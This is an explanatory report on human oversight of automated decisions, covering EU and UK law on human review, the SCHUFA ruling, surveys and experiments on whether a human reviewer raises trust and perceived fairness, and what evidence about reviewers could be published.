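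Chiodo and colleagues argue that oversight can't be "effective" if the person can only approve or stop the system, and that EU law fails to explain which arrangement would be good enough. They prefer involved interaction. For example, before ranking candidates, a hiring tool might prompt the recruiter to specify which requirements are essential and whether a career break should count against someone. The recruiter would then know more about the ranking and could correct a bad assumption early.

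But this would make it harder to assign responsibility. If a recruiter answers 20 questions and the tool produces a discriminatory shortlist, it may be impossible to say which answer caused it. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. They suggest courts could borrow from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so each employer's liability depended on its share of the exposure. Shares of responsibility for a shortlist would be much harder to measure, but the principle would at least keep the recruiter from bearing all the responsibility.

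They base their preference for more interaction on theory and did not test it in an experiment. Developers who see hundreds of permission prompts often stop reading them, and a recruiter might also become careless if a tool asked her 20 questions about every vacancy. Questions that draw on her knowledge of the job may hold her attention better than requests to approve a command, but that needs testing.

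The AI Act gives overseers some protection because it imposes its duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer. Other laws can still apply to that individual, as the Tempe case showed under American law. The EDPS wants investigators to ask why a system produced so many alerts, or why the procedures left too little time, before they ask why one person missed a warning. An employer's records of workload and training would help a recruiter defend herself, if the employer has kept them.

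### The right to human intervention

EU data protection law addressed automated decisions before the AI Act did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Unlike Article 14, which regulates the design of a system regardless of whom it affects, Article 22 gives a right to the person the decision is about.

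An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court asked whether the final decision on a loan was decisively based on the automated score. If so, the score itself could count as an automated decision, even though someone at the bank could have decided otherwise.

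Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer might train its recruiters, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority, yet they might still reject nearly everyone with a low score. The SCHUFA test depends on what actually determined the outcome, so it would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. It does not settle how much influence a score can have before it becomes decisive.

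The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 of the GDPR but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most decisions that significantly affect people without a human, provided that they tell those people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

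The British approach avoids paying people to approve thousands of routine decisions they barely read, and a reviewer who sees only contested cases can spend longer on each. But it mainly protects people who know something went wrong and have the time and confidence to complain. In the Dutch benefits affair, few of the people selected by the model formally objected.

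## Whether people trust an AI system more when a human is involved

Surveys and experiments give some support to the claim that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved, but the effect depends on the decision and on who the human is. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim but doesn't test it. Policymakers expect human review to reassure people who ask for it after an automated decision, even though those people usually can't see what the reviewer does. They may learn that an official confirmed the decision, but not how long the official spent on the file.

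### What people say would make them trust AI

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 1,000 people in each country answered online, and in most countries the sample matched the adult population by age, gender and region. Half the respondents had a university education, so the results may be less representative where few people have degrees or internet access. The University of Melbourne researchers worked independently, but the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG jointly funded the study. KPMG sells advice on AI, so it could benefit from a finding that organisations need better safeguards.

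Each respondent answered questions about one randomly chosen subject: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Overall, 46% were willing to trust the AI they were asked about, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Willingness was highest for AI in health care, at 52%, and lowest for AI in hiring and promotion, at 42%. The share willing to trust AI was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones, and it ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria.

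In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share who felt worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. The researchers suggest that people have learned more about AI's limits by using it. If so, people's trust may now better match how reliable the systems are, but a survey can't show that unless reliability is measured too.

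The survey also asked whether certain safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. 84% said they would be more willing if a human could correct, override or challenge its output. But 84% said the same about monitoring its accuracy, training the employees who use it, and having laws on responsible use. The figure was 86% for the right to keep one's data out of the system, and was clearly lower only for assurance by an independent third party, at 74%.

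These answers are weak evidence that a human makes a special difference. Respondents gave nothing up by agreeing, and they didn't have to choose between the safeguards or say how much more they would trust the system. The question also described a system that allows human intervention, without specifying whether anyone ever intervenes.

Another question forced employees to choose how humans and AI should share managers' decisions on matters such as hiring, promotion and pay. The most popular answer, chosen by 45%, gave humans 75% of the decision and AI 25%. Another 29% preferred an equal split, 14% wanted no AI and 12% wanted AI to have most or all of the decision.

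People can seem much more hostile to AI when a question doesn't offer the option of a person and an AI sharing the work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that 57% of people found automated screening of job applications unacceptable and 56% said the same of criminal risk assessment for parole. Answers may also differ because researchers asked at different times and in different places, but someone who rejects automated screening may still accept a recruiter who uses a score.

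### Experiments that change the human's role

Experiments can separate the effect of a human from the effect of other safeguards by describing the same decision to different people and changing only who makes it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, did this for three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which students to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. The Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, funded the work. Participants rated the fairness of one of four procedures without knowing how any particular case turned out:

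1. A human decided alone.
2. A human decided, with an algorithm's assessment as additional information.
3. A human was formally in charge but mostly just relied on the algorithm's assessment.
4. The algorithm decided alone.

People rated the second procedure the fairest and the fourth the least fair. They saw little difference between a human who did all the work and one who left most of it to the machine. Their ratings differed partly because they expected some procedures to be more accurate than others.

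The third procedure is close to a test of a nominal reviewer. Participants noticed her passivity, since they rated her procedure below the one in which the human was fully involved. But they still preferred it to having no human at all, even though the machine made most of the decisions in practice.

In real life, people would have more trouble noticing how much the human defers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants this, but an agency would more likely say only that an official made the final decision. Many people would probably then imagine a careful official and rate the procedure more like the second procedure than the third. The experiment did not test this.

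Other studies disagree about whether a human with AI seems fairer than a human alone. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but purely human decisions seemed fairer still. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Simmons in which 600 participants considered bail decisions equally fair whether or not the judge used a computer program. In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, 572 participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided without AI. Studies more consistently find that people prefer some human involvement to none, at least for decisions by courts and public agencies.

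Officials may overestimate how much human involvement reassures the public if they judge by their own reactions. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compares 842 senior Finnish administrators with 3,245 citizens, using experiments about child protection. Both groups saw decisions as more legitimate when a human had discretion and when the algorithm was transparent, but the effects were larger among the administrators.

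### Which decision, and which human

Whether people see algorithms as being as fair as humans depends on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people thought algorithms and human managers were about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They thought humans were fairer at tasks that call for human skills, because they believed algorithms lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements.

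The evidence is mixed on whether people most want a human involved when the stakes are highest. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite work by Araujo and colleagues in which people judged algorithms fairer than humans when decisions had severe consequences, such as whether to bring criminal charges, but several other studies of courts found the opposite.

People also compare the machine with the human who would replace it. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force employed too few black officers. In another study, German students thought an algorithm would be fairer and less biased than a university's admissions committee. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated human decisions as less fair in policing than in the other two settings. An agency that people already consider biased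 may therefore gain little trust by announcing that its own staff check the algorithm.

Some of the disagreement may come from how studies measure trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many defined trust incompletely or not at all. Fairness, legitimacy and acceptance are also different from trust. For example, a person can accept a parking fine as fair without being willing to depend on the system that issued it.

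### Giving reasons instead of adding a person

Some of what people miss in an automated decision may be an explanation. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three decisions by public authorities, made either by a human or automatically. One was about a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of her home. Depending on the group, participants saw:

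- the decision with no reason;
- a statement that it followed the applicable regulations;
- the general criteria for the decision;
- the criteria and how they applied to her case;
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another result.

Participants rated automated decisions as less fair overall. Both kinds of decision seemed fairer when they came with reasons specific to the case than when they came with general criteria or no reason. Case-specific reasons raised the fairness ratings of automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap and in some cases practically closed it.

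Like a visible reviewer, a good explanation can raise trust in a bad system. The participants read reasons that the researchers had written for imaginary cases, and a real system could give a convincing reason based on a wrong fact. But the mother can check a specific reason. If the letter says she lives too far from the daycare centre, she can measure the distance and object. A sentence saying that an official reviewed her application doesn't help her find a mistake.

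### An easy tool that people may not check

Researchers who use AI to summarise evidence are responsible for checking its output, but they may trust it too soon. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested their prototype, CoSLR, which helps researchers find studies on a question and report on them. The user must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the tool for about 15 minutes.

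Users found the system fairly easy to use, with an average usability rating of 3.78 out of 5, and 27 of them rated it highly. When Islam and colleagues asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", the average rating was only 3.02. Twenty-two people (34.9%) gave a 4 or 5, 22 were neutral and 19 gave a 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues interpret these high trust ratings as willingness to accept the output unchecked. One click can be enough to pass a checkpoint, so users who gave those ratings could approve a report without reading it.

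Someone who gave a high rating might still do the check, and nobody observed participants doing a full review. The study also didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so its results can't show which participants trusted the tool too much. But their ratings covered the whole scale from 1 to 5, so unless the tool worked far better on some topics than on others, some participants must have trusted it too much or too little. Questions about usability alone would not have revealed this.

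People who trusted the output more also expected the tool to save them more time, although nobody had completed a review with it. Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect people's general attitude to AI. They suggest making checkpoints harder to pass where a mistake would do the most damage, for example by requiring users to open a cited source before they approve a claim.

The Melbourne survey found that employees who trusted AI more at work tended to examine its output less critically, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as knowledge of AI. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an organisation can weaken oversight by raising its employees' trust in AI.

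### What a human is worth if accuracy stays the same

If an agency hired an official who confirmed every decision its algorithm made, the error rate would stay the same, but the experiments suggest that many people would consider the procedure fairer. This reassurance could do harm, because some people might accept a wrong decision that they would have challenged if they had known a machine had made it.

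People may not look closely at the safeguards that protect them. In the Melbourne survey, those who thought their country regulated AI adequately were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67), but 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on it. Some of them may have assumed that adequate rules existed because they already trusted AI. A human reviewer whom people never see could reassure them in the same way.

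A good reply to this argument is that accuracy is only part of what people want from an authority. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise research on procedural justice, which finds that people also care whether decision-makers are neutral and treat them with respect. Someone may feel that a program has treated her as a data point even when its answer is right. An official who listens to her and takes responsibility for the answer gives her something that a more accurate program might not. People are also more likely to cooperate with authorities they consider fair.

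A route of appeal is valuable even if it hardly changes the overall error rate. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions about payments to families, and 500 of them wrongly withhold money. If only 4% of the wronged families appeal, and all of them win, the error rate falls from 5% to 4.8%, but 20 families get the money they were owed.

This reply is a reason to have an official who can hear an appeal, explain a decision and change it, but not one who confirms everything, because then people don't get the respect and accountability they think they are getting. An agency that justifies its reviewers on these grounds should therefore be able to show that people can reach them and that appeals sometimes succeed.

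### Evidence the public could use

People affected by a system can't watch the reviewers at work, so they need published evidence. Override rates are the easiest to publish, but they are much more informative if an agency also reports whom the overrides helped or hurt and how many appeals succeeded.

Error rates are more useful if the agency gives one for the system's original outputs and another for the final decisions, because the difference shows what the reviewers contributed. Suppose outside experts judge 500 random cases without seeing either answer, and find that reviewers corrected 10 of the system's errors but changed 5 of its right answers to wrong ones. This is weak evidence that the reviewers helped, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time if their changes were equally likely to help or harm. With 5,000 cases and the same proportions, the figures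 would be 100 and 50, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A small agency might have to combine several years of cases to have enough.

Incident reports can reveal rare failures that are hard to see in averages, such as the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because an honest company may report more incidents than a careless one. Comparisons between companies are fair only if they all have to report the same kinds of incident.

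Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard that would show measures of a system's fairness, the date and source of the data, and whether an independent body had audited the company's figures, with a link to earlier audits. The figures would start as the company's own yearly assessment, so an independent audit would be essential to give people a reason to believe them. The dashboard would also need to show how human reviewers' overrides affect different groups.

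Most people would never read such a dashboard, but journalists, lawyers and patient groups could, and they could warn everyone else. Outside assurance was the least popular safeguard in the Melbourne survey, perhaps because an unnamed third party seems more remote than a human who can step in. But without outside assurance, people have to rely on an organisation's own account of what that human does. Publishing the evidence could also reduce trust. If auditors found that reviewers corrected almost nothing, people would have good reason to trust the system no more than the algorithm alone.
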